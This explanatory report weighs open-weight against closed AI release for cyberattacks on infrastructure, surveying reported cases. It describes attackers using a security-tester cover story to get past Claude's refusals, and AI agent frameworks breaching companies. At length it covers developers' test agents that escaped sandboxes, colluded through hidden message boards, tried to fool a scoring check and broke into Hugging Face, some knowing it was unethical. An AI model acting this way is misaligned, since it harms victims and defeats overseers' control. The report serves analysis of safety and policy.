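# Open or closed AI models: which release is safer against infrastructure hacking

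## What open and closed release mean, and what has to be judged

An AI model that can write software can also find mistakes in software, including some that let an outsider take over the computer running it. Developers release such models in two broad ways. The developer of a closed model keeps it on computers the developer controls and offers access as a service. The developer of an open-weight model publishes it as a file that anyone may download, run and change. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about which is safer when the model is good at hacking and the possible targets include power grids, hospitals and waterworks.

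### Weights

A model turns a user's question into numbers, puts them through a long series of calculations and turns the result back into text. The weights are the numbers that fix what those calculations do. In a 2024 report on openly available weights, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) describes them as the values that determine what output a given input produces. A program sets them during training by running the model on an enormous number of examples and adjusting the weights a little each time. The design of the calculations and the training data matter too, but their effect reaches the user through the weights.

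OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open-weight models. The larger has 116.8 billion weights in a 60.8 GiB file, which fits on a memory stick. Training it took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, but running it takes only one chip with 80 GB of memory. The smaller model runs on a machine with 16 GB, about what a good laptop has. Anyone with the file therefore has the product of all that training and can run the model without the developer. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little more on new examples to change its behaviour, at a small fraction of the original cost.

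### The range of release forms

"Open" and "closed" are ends of a scale. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, set out six levels of access, and Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use a version with seven:

| Form of release | What an outsider can do | Who holds the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully closed | Nothing | The developer |
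| Hosted application | Use the model through an app or website | The developer |
| API (a connection for other software) | Send requests from their own programs | The developer |
| API with fine-tuning | Also have a variant trained for their own needs | The developer |
| Open-weight | Download, run and modify the model | Anyone |
| Weights, code and data, with restrictions | Also study how the developer built it, within licence limits | Anyone |
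| Fully open | The same, without limits on use | Anyone |

Anthropic's Claude 4 is an example of API access; Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 are open-weight.

Some arrangements depend on who the user is and do not fit neatly into any row. Under trusted access, a developer gives a model's stronger hacking functions only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. Under gated download, approved users get the weights themselves. A developer can also stage a release, starting with a small group and widening it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes how this was done with GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners tested the model in controlled settings, wider access and an API followed, and the weights were released only after the safety evaluations. Z.AI, which makes GLM, co-wrote the framework, so this account is partly the developer's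 own. Gated download is the least reliable of these arrangements, because once an approved user has the weights, keeping them from everyone else depends on that user's honesty and computer security.

People often call open-weight models "open source", which is usually wrong. Source code is the text that programmers write, and open source software is software whose code anyone may read, change and pass on. Version 1.0 of the Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition requires the model's weights, the complete code for training and running it, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. If the developer cannot share the data itself, a full description of it is enough. Most published models do not meet this definition.

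For hacking, though, the missing data and code matter less than they do for science, because someone who wants to repurpose a model needs the weights. Licence terms are also a weak barrier. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue that technical access to the weights is the more pressing concern because licences are hard to enforce. The most important line in the table is therefore between the fourth and fifth rows, where the weights leave the developer's control.

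### Flaws, exploits, patches and agents

In an invented example, a water company's engineers log in from home through a server program that hundreds of other firms also use. The program reserves memory for a 256-character user name, but its programmer forgot to make it check that the name fits. A longer name overwrites the neighbouring memory, where the program records which instruction to run next.

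That missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw that someone can use to break the program's security. An exploit is working code, or a set of steps, that takes advantage of the flaw. Here it might be an overlong user name whose last few characters send the program to instructions the attacker chose, giving the attacker control of the server without a password. A patch is a change that removes the flaw, and here it might be a single line that rejects long names. The program's maker writes the patch, but it protects only the firms that install it. A flaw the maker doesn't yet know about is called a zero-day, because the maker has had zero days to fix it.

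An attacker who controls a water utility's login server still has to get from the office network to the operational technology before they can control the water supply. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as the pumps.

A model that answers a single question might point out the missing check. An agent is a model connected to tools such as a browser or a command line, so it can carry out a task over many steps. An agent testing the login program could fetch the code, start a copy on a spare machine, send it longer and longer names until it crashed, and then rework the input until it gave the agent control, all without a person typing anything in between. The water company's security staff would want this test done before an attacker does it.

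### One request, hosted and downloaded

Suppose a user gives a model the code of that login program and asks it to find a way in without a password and write the exploit. A professional tester and a criminal could make this request in exactly the same words.

If the model is closed, the request goes to computers that the developer controls. The developer can see the text, the account that sent it and that account's other requests. A filter can block the request before the model processes it, the model may refuse because of its training, and another filter can block the answer before the user sees it. These filters and trained refusals, along with account checks, monitoring and bans, are the safeguards against misuse. If staff later notice that the same account has sent login code from twenty utilities, they can ban the account. If they find a wording that gets past the filter, they can change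 the filter for every customer at once. They can also switch off the hacking functions or the whole model.

A developer can use these powers badly. It has to guess a user's purpose from text, and the user can lie. Users also find prompts that get around a closed model's refusals (jailbreaks), and NTIA points out that fine-tuning through an API can weaken the model's protections too.

If the same user downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own computer, the developer can't see the requests, filter them or ban the user. The only safeguard left is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which a person who has the weights can often undo with further training. The developer may later publish a safer version, but the old one will still work. OpenAI acknowledged that if attackers fine-tuned its own open-weight models for harm, it would have no way to add protections or revoke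 access. Businesses that build on these models may have to add for themselves the protections that OpenAI includes in its hosted service.

Websites that distribute models can remove a file, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misuse, but anyone who already has a copy can still share it. A developer can therefore open a closed model later but cannot reverse an open release.

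Releasing a model's weights does not make it usable to people without the computing power to run it, so *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) separates release from usable access. This limit matters more for larger models. The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware and expertise, so many users rent them from hosting companies. These companies know which models they are serving, and *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) suggests that developers could work with them on some monitoring. That would catch careless misuse, but a well-funded attacker can buy the hardware or find a host that does not monitor use.

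### What counts as critical infrastructure

Critical infrastructure means the systems a society depends on, such as power, water, hospitals, payments and telecommunications. US law has defined it since 2001 as "systems and assets, whether physical or virtual" whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety. The glossary entry *critical infrastructure sectors* from NIST, the US standards institute, lists sixteen sectors, including information technology and communications alongside energy, water and healthcare.

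Listing individual sites proved a poor way to apply the definition. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security's database grew from 160 assets in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, when it included petting zoos and water parks. Policy has since shifted somewhat towards protecting functions, such as electricity supply, and studying how the systems behind them depend on one another.

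If infrastructure is defined by its function, it includes shared software. A hospital, a bank and a power company may all use the same web server, the program that answers requests from browsers, and the same encryption library, the code that keeps outsiders from reading their traffic. Jen Easterly, then director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), said in *Keynote by CISA Director Jen Easterly* that the vast majority of critical infrastructure relies on open source software. Industrial control products, which run physical equipment, also contain open source components, and CISA's *Securing Open Source software in operational technology* offers guidance on them. One flaw in a shared component can expose many organisations to attack at once. CISA's *Open Source Software Security Roadmap* cites Log4shell, a vulnerability in widely used logging code, as an example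 of how widely the effects can spread.

Whether a flaw endangers a service depends on where the software runs and what an intruder can reach from there, so not every web server flaw threatens the power grid.

### Three questions that need separate answers

Arguments about releasing a model that can hack tend to mix up three questions: whether the model helps attackers, whether the developer controls its own systems, and whether defenders can use the model. For the same model, the answer can be yes to one question and no to another.

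A release has to be judged by its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what people could do without it. NTIA measures this against closed models, older technology such as search engines, and open-weight models already available. If a model that anyone can download today can already find the overlong user name flaw in the water company's login program, a second such model adds little risk of that kind. If only closed models can find it, the added risk depends heavily on the open-closed lag, the time between a capability appearing in a closed model and in an open-weight one. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, treats this lag as time for defenders to prepare. A known weakness of the marginal measure is that several releases can each add an acceptable amount of risk but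 a large amount together. It also matters whether the evidence shows that a model can complete a hacking exercise, that someone attempted an attack, or that an attack caused confirmed damage.

Control by the developer concerns what happens inside the company, where agents run during training and testing before any customer sees the model. An agent that gets out of its test environment can do harm whether the company planned to release the weights or keep them closed, so developers of open-weight models face this problem too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats misuse of open-weight models and loss of control over AI inside developers as separate priorities. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. That is a reasonable reading of thin evidence,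 though everyone who runs a downloaded model as an agent also has to contain it. For closed models, control also includes keeping the weights secret, because a thief who copies them has everything a downloader has.

Defenders often rely on the same features of open-weight models that worry people about attackers. A water company's staff can run an open-weight model on their own machines, without sending details of their network to anyone, and adapt it to their equipment. No provider can change or withdraw the model during an emergency. A closed model may be more capable, but its filters may block security testers as well as attackers, unless the testers have trusted access. With either kind of model, finding flaws helps the company only if someone writes and installs the patches.

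Before comparing open and closed release, someone would have to consider how a model could lead to an attack on infrastructure, how much control the developer has over its agents and weights, how well open models can hack, how strong their safeguards are, and what defenders can do with either kind of model. The following sections cover these questions in that order.

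## Trace how a model can lead to an attack on infrastructure

A model can contribute to an attack on infrastructure in four ways, which differ in who acts and who can stop the attack.

| Route | Who acts | Who could stop it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse of a hosted closed model | A customer, or someone using a customer's stolen account | The developer, by refusing or filtering requests and banning accounts |
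| Misuse of downloaded weights | Anyone with the file and a machine to run it | The developer, but only before release; after that a hosting company, if the attacker rents the computing power |
| Theft of closed weights | A spy service, a criminal gang or a dishonest employee | The developer, until the thief has a copy |
| A developer's own agent acting without permission | The agent, during training, testing or internal work | The developer, by containing the agent and watching it |

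The organisation under attack can also block any of these routes if its own security is good. OpenAI's agents took the fourth route in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that distributes models.

Keeping a model closed blocks only the second route, and publishing its weights only removes the reason to steal them. Most public information about deliberate attacks concerns the first route.

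### An espionage campaign run through Claude

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In mid-September 2025, the company noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its coding agent, and traced it to a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

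The operators had built a program that split each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were running defensive tests. A person entered a target, and Claude then mapped its systems, looked for vulnerabilities and wrote exploits, mostly with standard open source testing tools. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reading the findings and approving the break-in.

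Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In a shorter summary, it says humans made perhaps four to six decisions per campaign, such as whether to move from scouting to exploitation. The company confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. Claude also slowed the attackers by overstating its findings, producing passwords that did not work and presenting public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

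The case shows that a closed developer can respond to an attack, but may do so late. Anthropic banned accounts as it found them during a ten-day investigation, and it warned victims. But the attackers had already used a fairly simple cover story to get around Claude's training to refuse, and some of their intrusions had succeeded.

Several security researchers doubted the account. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes Daniel Card, who called it "a marketing stunt", and Kevin Beaumont, who objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the digital traces that let other organisations check whether the same intruder has been in their systems. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, did not believe attackers could get so much more cooperation out of the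 models than everybody else does. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports that Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told a US senator that people who wanted regulatory capture (rules bent to suit an industry's own members) were manipulating him. Meta published open-weight models, so LeCun's employer had a stake in the argument too.

Beaumont's objection is the most serious, because without the traces outsiders can't check the number of victims or Claude's share of the work. Anthropic infers that share partly from the pace of the requests, which is weak evidence, since ordinary scanning programs also send several requests a second. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected the pace from "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, often several per second.

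*Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* reports another objection, that agents could not yet carry out multi-step tasks without human input. But within a year, outsiders observed agents doing so.

### Criminals who leave the work to agents

In August 2025, before the GTG-1002 report, Anthropic announced that one hacker had used Claude Code to extort at least 17 companies, according to Semafor's *Hackers use Anthropic's AI in large-scale cybercrime attempt* (2025). A person still directed that operation.

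An October 2026 Reuters story, which NDTV published as *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*, describes hacking that was closer to fully automated. Hackers were using Cairn, an open source program for running AI agents, and had accidentally left about two dozen copies visible on the internet. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, found the copies and could watch the hackers work.

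The busiest of these hackers wrote in Chinese and gave the agents fewer than 100 characters of instructions. From 25 September, the agents tried to break into more than 1,200 e-commerce sites in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. They got into sites belonging to more than 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere. A successful intrusion typically took around 23 hours. Fagerland estimated that using the models cost roughly $5,000, or $50 per success.

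In one attack, the agents found no weakness in a large company's public application, so they searched records for related systems and found a control panel. They discovered a subtle flaw in how it processed data and, after hours of trial and error, reported that they could run commands on the server.

This is better evidence of autonomy than Anthropic's report, because someone outside the developer observed the attacks and Reuters identified the victims from the hacker's own records. Deere, SharkNinja and two smaller businesses acknowledged incidents. The damage is much less clear. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took, Deere said it had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information, and SharkNinja said the site held only product support material. These were not attacks on infrastructure, though the same methods would work on a utility's website.

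The hacker appeared to be using both DeepSeek and Claude Code. Claude is closed, while DeepSeek publishes its weights and also sells hosted access. Reuters does not say which form of DeepSeek the hacker used, so it is unknown whether DeepSeek could have banned the hacker.

### ARTEX

ARTEX is a program that directs AI agents through a penetration test, an attack that a system's owner orders to find its weaknesses. A developer using the name Autumn-27 released it as open source in July 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* (2026), the user sets the targets, and a model breaks the job into objectives that the program can check. Planner and worker agents then scout and attack the targets, and a reporting agent writes up the results with steps for repeating them. Microsoft found no new attack techniques in ARTEX, which relies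 on existing testing tools.

ARTEX allows attacks on a large scale. Microsoft blames Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, for using ARTEX against hundreds of organisations from September 2026 and for a break-in at ConnectWise, a company that sells IT management software. The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026) quotes Microsoft's finding that the group tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customer environments, at 2,900 attempts a minute. Most of the targeting failed, but the group gained lasting privileged access to the cloud systems of "many organizations", in several cases less than three hours after first targeting them. Energy companies are among the group's usual targets, but Microsoft's reported findings do not include any interruption to power supplies.

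By late November Microsoft had named six Chinese and North Korean groups that use ARTEX. One of them, Salt Typhoon, is known for breaking into US telephone companies. The developer had stopped publishing the code after seeing the misuse, but TechRadar's *Microsoft says Chinese and North Korean hacking groups are now actively using* reports that thousands of copies and rebranded versions were already circulating.

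An attack with ARTEX may involve an open or a closed model, because the program, according to Microsoft, "can use any AI model". Reports of the Storm-0940 campaign don't name the model. Kiến Thức's *Hacker dùng AI miễn phí nhắm vào ngân hàng Đông Nam Á* reports that the security company CrowdStrike identified Claude as the model in an attack on South Korean financial institutions.

Some ARTEX users don't pay for their models. Amazon's cloud business set up decoy servers that imitated AI services, and agents running ARTEX sent these servers requests that contained records of the agents' own campaigns. *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* reports that in the largest of these campaigns, the attackers were stealing the keys that give customers access to AI models and using the stolen keys to hunt for more. Even if a developer had checked its customers' identities, these requests would appear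 to come from a customer it trusts. The developer could cancel the key, but if the attacker's program accepts any model, the attacker can switch to another provider or to downloaded weights.

None of these cases is a confirmed break-in with a model running on the attacker's own hardware. Hackers may prefer closed models because those models are better at hacking. Attacks with self-hosted models may also be harder to trace to a model. Anthropic found GTG-1002 by looking at its own service, but a developer can't see how a downloaded model is used, and Fagerland saw the Cairn attacks only because the hackers had left their servers open. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence that open-weight models are safe.

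### From the office network to the pumps

Most of these intrusions went no further than websites, email or databases. An attacker who wants to stop a water supply must take three more steps.

The attacker first has to reach the operational technology, which water companies usually keep on a separate network with a few gateways that pass readings to the office. The attacker has to find and get through a gateway, unless the company has connected the equipment directly to the internet.

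The attacker must then understand how the industrial process works. Sending a command to an industrial controller is easy, as Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) points out, but most commands do no lasting harm. At an Israeli food producer, an intruder who understood refrigeration switched the refrigeration system's valves to manual and fixed them open, so liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors and destroyed them. Engineers needed most of a week to rebuild the system.

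Finally, the attacker has to get past the safeguards that would prevent or limit the damage, such as automatic limits, alarms, relief valves and staff who notice a problem. The intruder in the Israeli case took the valves out of automatic control by switching them to manual, and changed the controller's password to lock the operators out. Attackers can also falsify readings. Since at least March 2026, a group that US agencies believe is linked to Iran has been using the manufacturer's configuration software to connect to exposed controllers in American water and energy systems. The group needed no exploit, and in some cases it changed the figures on the operators' screens.

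Attackers often fail at one of these steps. ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water treatment and desalination plants, was meant to raise chlorine levels and water pressure. An error in how it checked for the right target made it delete itself. It would have failed even without that error, because its developers never finished the code that sends commands to the equipment.

Help Net Security does not attribute any of these three cases to AI, but the cases are useful for judging what a model would have to add.

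### AI-assisted attempts on utilities

The clearest case of an attacker using AI against a utility is an intrusion at the water and drainage company of Monterrey, Mexico. It was part of a campaign against Mexican government bodies between December 2025 and February 2026. The security company Gambit recovered the attacker's files, and Dragos, which specialises in industrial systems, examined more than 350 of them for its *AI in the Breach* (2026).

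The attacker was already inside the office network in January and asked Claude to explore it. Claude found a server that connected the office to the industrial equipment. Although the attacker had shown no interest in or knowledge of such equipment, Claude identified the server's purpose and rated it an important target. It then read the manufacturer's documentation, compiled a list of default and company-specific passwords, and tried them in bulk. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker got any further.

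Both models in this case were closed. Claude did most of the technical work, including writing a 17,000-line attack program and revising it during the intrusion. *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that the attacker had used GPT-4.1 to analyse and summarise the stolen material, and that OpenAI had banned the accounts. Both developers' safeguards failed to prevent the attempt, and the water company's choice of passwords stopped it at the gateway.

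Claude helped the attacker with the first step by identifying the gateway. The Monterrey files contain no test of whether it also knew how to cause damage, such as which pump setting would burst a pipe. Help Net Security therefore goes too far when it argues that Claude, by recognising the gateway, supplied the knowledge whose scarcity has kept attacks on machinery rare. Dragos concluded that current models offered no new capabilities specific to industrial systems and mainly saved time, since Claude identified the gateway within hours. Still, the attacker came to steal data and ended up trying to enter a water system because Claude had pointed it out.

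News reports from later in 2026 describe the threat in stronger terms. In August, Sabin (2026) wrote in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* that AI was "supercharging" hacks of utilities. A series of attacks hit US water systems that month, and Jones (2026), in *What we know so far about the hacking campaign*, names Iran-linked groups as suspects. Naming suspects doesn't show that the attackers used AI, and the campaign against exposed controllers earlier in the year had succeeded with ordinary software.

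Laboratory tests went further than Monterrey. Jones (2026) reports in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* that Claude could help hackers plan attacks on programmable logic controllers, the small computers that switch pumps and valves. The controllers included types that water utilities use. The test cost $536 and took eight hours, according to Security Affairs' *$536 and 8 Hours*. Claude needed heavy guidance, and the controller kept crashing before the attack code could run. After Claude solved that problem, it produced two working exploits in 12 minutes. One made the controller send harmless network signals, which proved control of the device without disrupting anything connected to it.

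### The refrigeration test and the French supermarkets

On the night of 11 to 12 October 2026, attackers took over refrigeration systems in French supermarkets. The finance minister told parliament that the attack affected about 700 of the country's 10,000 supermarkets, according to Hindustan Times' *Cyberattack targets refrigerators at French supermarkets*. The attackers triggered defrosting and raised temperatures to as much as 50°C. Food spoiled, sprinklers flooded a stockroom and there were reports of fires. The head of the Intermarché chain expected losses of tens of millions of euros nationwide, according to ITPro's *French fridges hacked in country-wide supermarket attack*. The attack caused confirmed physical damage on a large scale, although the minister said the food supply was not at risk.

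Soon afterwards Claroty, a company that secures industrial equipment, published a test on a refrigeration controller made by Danfoss, one of the manufacturers whose products the attackers had hit. *28 minutes et 6 dollars* (Techniques de l'Ingénieur, 2026) has the fullest account of the test. Claroty's researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, a closed model, the controller's publicly available software, references to known vulnerabilities and some analysis tools. After 28 minutes and about $6 of model use, they could run any command on the device with the highest privileges.

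Claroty itself had documented the flaws in August, so Claude did not discover them. Claude correctly identified two of them but got the login bypass wrong until the researchers redirected it and gave it a better tool for reverse-engineering the software. The test took place on a laboratory device and ended with control of it, so no food spoiled. This is good evidence that a model can quickly turn published flaws into a working attack with an expert's help, but it is much weaker evidence of what a novice could do without that help.

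The test also does not show that the French attackers used AI. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, said in its newsletter that this was widely speculated but not publicly confirmed. A technician saw several settings change every second, which suggests automation, but a simple script could do that. *Cyberattack raised refrigerator temperatures in French supermarkets*, published by UA.News, reports that specialists thought the attackers had most likely used traditional methods on devices that did not need to be online. It is also unclear whether the attackers used the flaws from Claroty's test. Danfoss said that most of the affected systems were older products that no longer received updates, and Hindustan Times reports no link between the attack and the model that Claroty tested.

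The attack was simpler than the one on the Israeli compressors because the controllers were reachable from the internet, so the attackers did not have to cross an office network, and because defrosting is a normal function of the equipment. Amir Preminger, Claroty's chief technology officer, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *French Supermarket Cyber-Attack Impacts More Refrigeration Controllers* that he did not consider it sophisticated, although somebody had to know that starting a defrost would do the damage. A model could save an attacker time against equipment this exposed and help them reach more shops at once, but a person with ordinary skills could have done the rest without one.

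## Check whether the developer can contain its own agents

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack, agents running on them got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. Nobody had directed them to attack it, whereas in the attacks described so far, somebody outside the developer chose the target. Nine days after OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations during its own tests. Both companies withhold the weights of their strongest models, and the safety argument for doing so assumes that the developer controls the model. The incidents put that assumption in doubt, which is why US developers of closed models came under official scrutiny.

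Two documents from 26 August 2026 give the fullest account of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's technical report covers events from April to late July, and in it the company admits several mistakes. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers how the agents reasoned and what they wrote to one another, mostly between 7 and 13 July. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, took no payment for the work, though OpenAI set the dates in scope and could remove non-public information from the text.

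### What OpenAI was testing

ExploitGym is a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each one, an agent gets a program with a known vulnerability and must write a working exploit. The agent proves that it got in by submitting a flag, a piece of data stored behind the program's defences. OpenAI wanted to know the most its models could do, so it ran them without the filters that block customers' hacking requests and let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow.

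One of the two models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. The other was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and had trained to persist at long tasks and work with other agents. The research model did most of what followed.

Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep it off the internet and away from other agents. Because software work needs ready-made packages of code, OpenAI let the agents fetch them from an internal store called Artifactory. The agents found flaws in the store, including some its maker did not know about, and used those flaws to pass requests through it to the internet. All the agents shared the same store, so they could also leave messages there for one another.

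The test gave the agents a reason to look for a way out. No model has solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and METR explains that some are impossible because the vulnerability does not allow a break-in. ExploitGym was not meant to include impossible tasks. Agents trained to keep going had no legitimate way to finish them, and many started probing their surroundings instead. The 198 unsolved tasks make up 22 percent of the test, but OpenAI found that they accounted for 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages.

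Training had also rewarded this sort of behaviour. In one earlier exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could query but not see. It exploited a weakness in the setup to reach the original and copied it into its answer, and the training program scored this as a success. When OpenAI reviewed the records, it found that such cheating and probing had increased over the training runs that produced the research model.

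### Two months of warnings

On 8 May, an agent in a training run needed some files from the internet and tried to get them by attacking the package store, but failed. Four days later, another agent left a note in the store for any agent that might have a file it needed: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and began to reply. By 26 May, agents were getting onto the internet through the store. Around then, an OpenAI team saw both the messages and some of the forbidden internet access.

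On 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator rights over the store. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using the store to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. However, the on-call team advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

The agents' traffic then grew so heavy that the store went down late on 4 July. Staff investigated and discovered a takeover, which the agents had carried out. The staff shut the store down, built a new one, blocked the flaws they had found and reported the vulnerability to the maker. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet again through the rebuilt store.

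Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed these signs or failed to act on them. "Failed to act on" fits the June alarm better, because the tool worked and people roughly understood what it had found. OpenAI also says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know how significant the messages between agents were. The company could have stopped its agents at any point in these two months, but mostly did not see a reason to.

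### The attack on Hugging Face

The experiments that began on 8 July launched tens of thousands of agents. According to METR, an agent with an impossible task set up a new message board in the store that evening to ask for help. More than 50 others joined within a few hours. By 13 July roughly 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack.

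One agent coordinated the work by sending out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that received them often passed parts on to others. To get results the rest could use, some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing the test. METR thinks a single agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved some of what the group did, even with much more time.

OpenAI's report says the agents were trying to find solutions to their tasks online. METR reached a more specific conclusion from the agents' messages and reasoning. Within hours, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing the test and inferred that the scoring program would also check how they got each flag and reject those obtained without the intended vulnerability. They wanted to fool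 this check, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for records of other test runs that might show how the scoring worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched the check on, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

METR's version is more convincing, since many of the agents had already concluded that their tasks had no solution to steal. Its exact numbers are less certain because the records were so long that METR had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which it says are often unreliable.

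On 10 July the agents found working Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed on the web. Early on 11 July one of them uploaded a dataset that made Hugging Face's servers reveal confidential information. By that afternoon agents were running commands on the servers, and in less than 13 hours they went from controlling one small part of a server to having administrator-level control across several groups of machines. They ran code on 41 of the processes that handle datasets, took passwords and keys for other internal systems, and downloaded four private code repositories. During the attack they also used an account at another company for storage and broke into a machine that a customer was renting from the cloud provider Modal.

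Hugging Face's first public statement, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), reported no evidence that anyone had tampered with the models and datasets the company offers to the public. This matters for infrastructure because many organisations build on files they download from Hugging Face. An intruder who altered those files could reach far more systems than the ones it broke into.

METR found agents that recognised in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and joined anyway because it would help the group's research. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 percent took part. These findings are inconsistent with Fortune (2026), which said before METR's report came out that the AI did not know it was hacking and was only completing a task. Fortune also quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped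 write Hugging Face's analysis, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things", which is consistent with METR's findings.

### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face detected the intrusion first. It used AI tools in its defence, including the open-weight model GLM-5.2, and cut off the agents' access on 13 July. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI system had attacked it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

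Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack but still did not know which model was behind them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reports that the company could not even tell whether the attacker was using a hosted model or an open-weight one.

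On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. Two days later a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alarm about agents breaking into OpenAI's own research systems, where they eventually reached a store of nearly a thousand passwords and keys. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company on 20 July. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the attack, and that its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. On 21 July OpenAI announced that it was responsible.

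The attack ended six days before any alarm led OpenAI to it. It ended because the victim shut the agents out and because many of the test runs had already finished. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said on 21 July that "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record.

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of the reasoning that models write out as they work. It says this system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, had it been running. That is encouraging, but it is easier to build an alarm that catches an attack once the attack has been studied. An alarm in June also went off in time, but the test continued.

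### Other incidents with developers' agents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own records. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber tests that day, and had found three break-ins by 24 July. The table lists these break-ins with the Hugging Face attack and two later cases.

| Developer | What its agents reached | Access gained | When it happened | When the public learned of it |
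| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Hugging Face | Administrator-level control of servers; private code and data | 11 to 13 July 2026 | 21 July |
| Anthropic | Three organisations | Unauthorised access to working systems | April 2026 onwards | 30 July |
| OpenAI | US government websites, including those of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Census Bureau | Only public information, according to OpenAI | Before late September 2026 | Late September |
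| Anthropic | Government sites at various levels; police in Philadelphia | Attempts at access; one false report of a homicide | Reported in October 2026 | October |

Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* names the models in the three July cases as Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Each was supposed to capture a flag from a simulated target but mistook the real systems it reached for part of the simulation. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler explains that the agents reached the open internet from a test environment that an outside company ran for Anthropic. They had not broken out in the way OpenAI's had. Anthropic identifies the outside company as Irregular and says that the models were running without the usual filters and monitoring but still had their safety training. Such training is of limited use if a model mistakes a real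 company for a practice target.

Anthropic's delay was longer than OpenAI's. The earliest of the three intrusions was in April, and Anthropic told the organisations on 27 July. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports that two of them had not noticed. Anthropic began its search because Hugging Face had caught OpenAI's agents, and without that discovery the two organisations would probably have remained unaware for longer.

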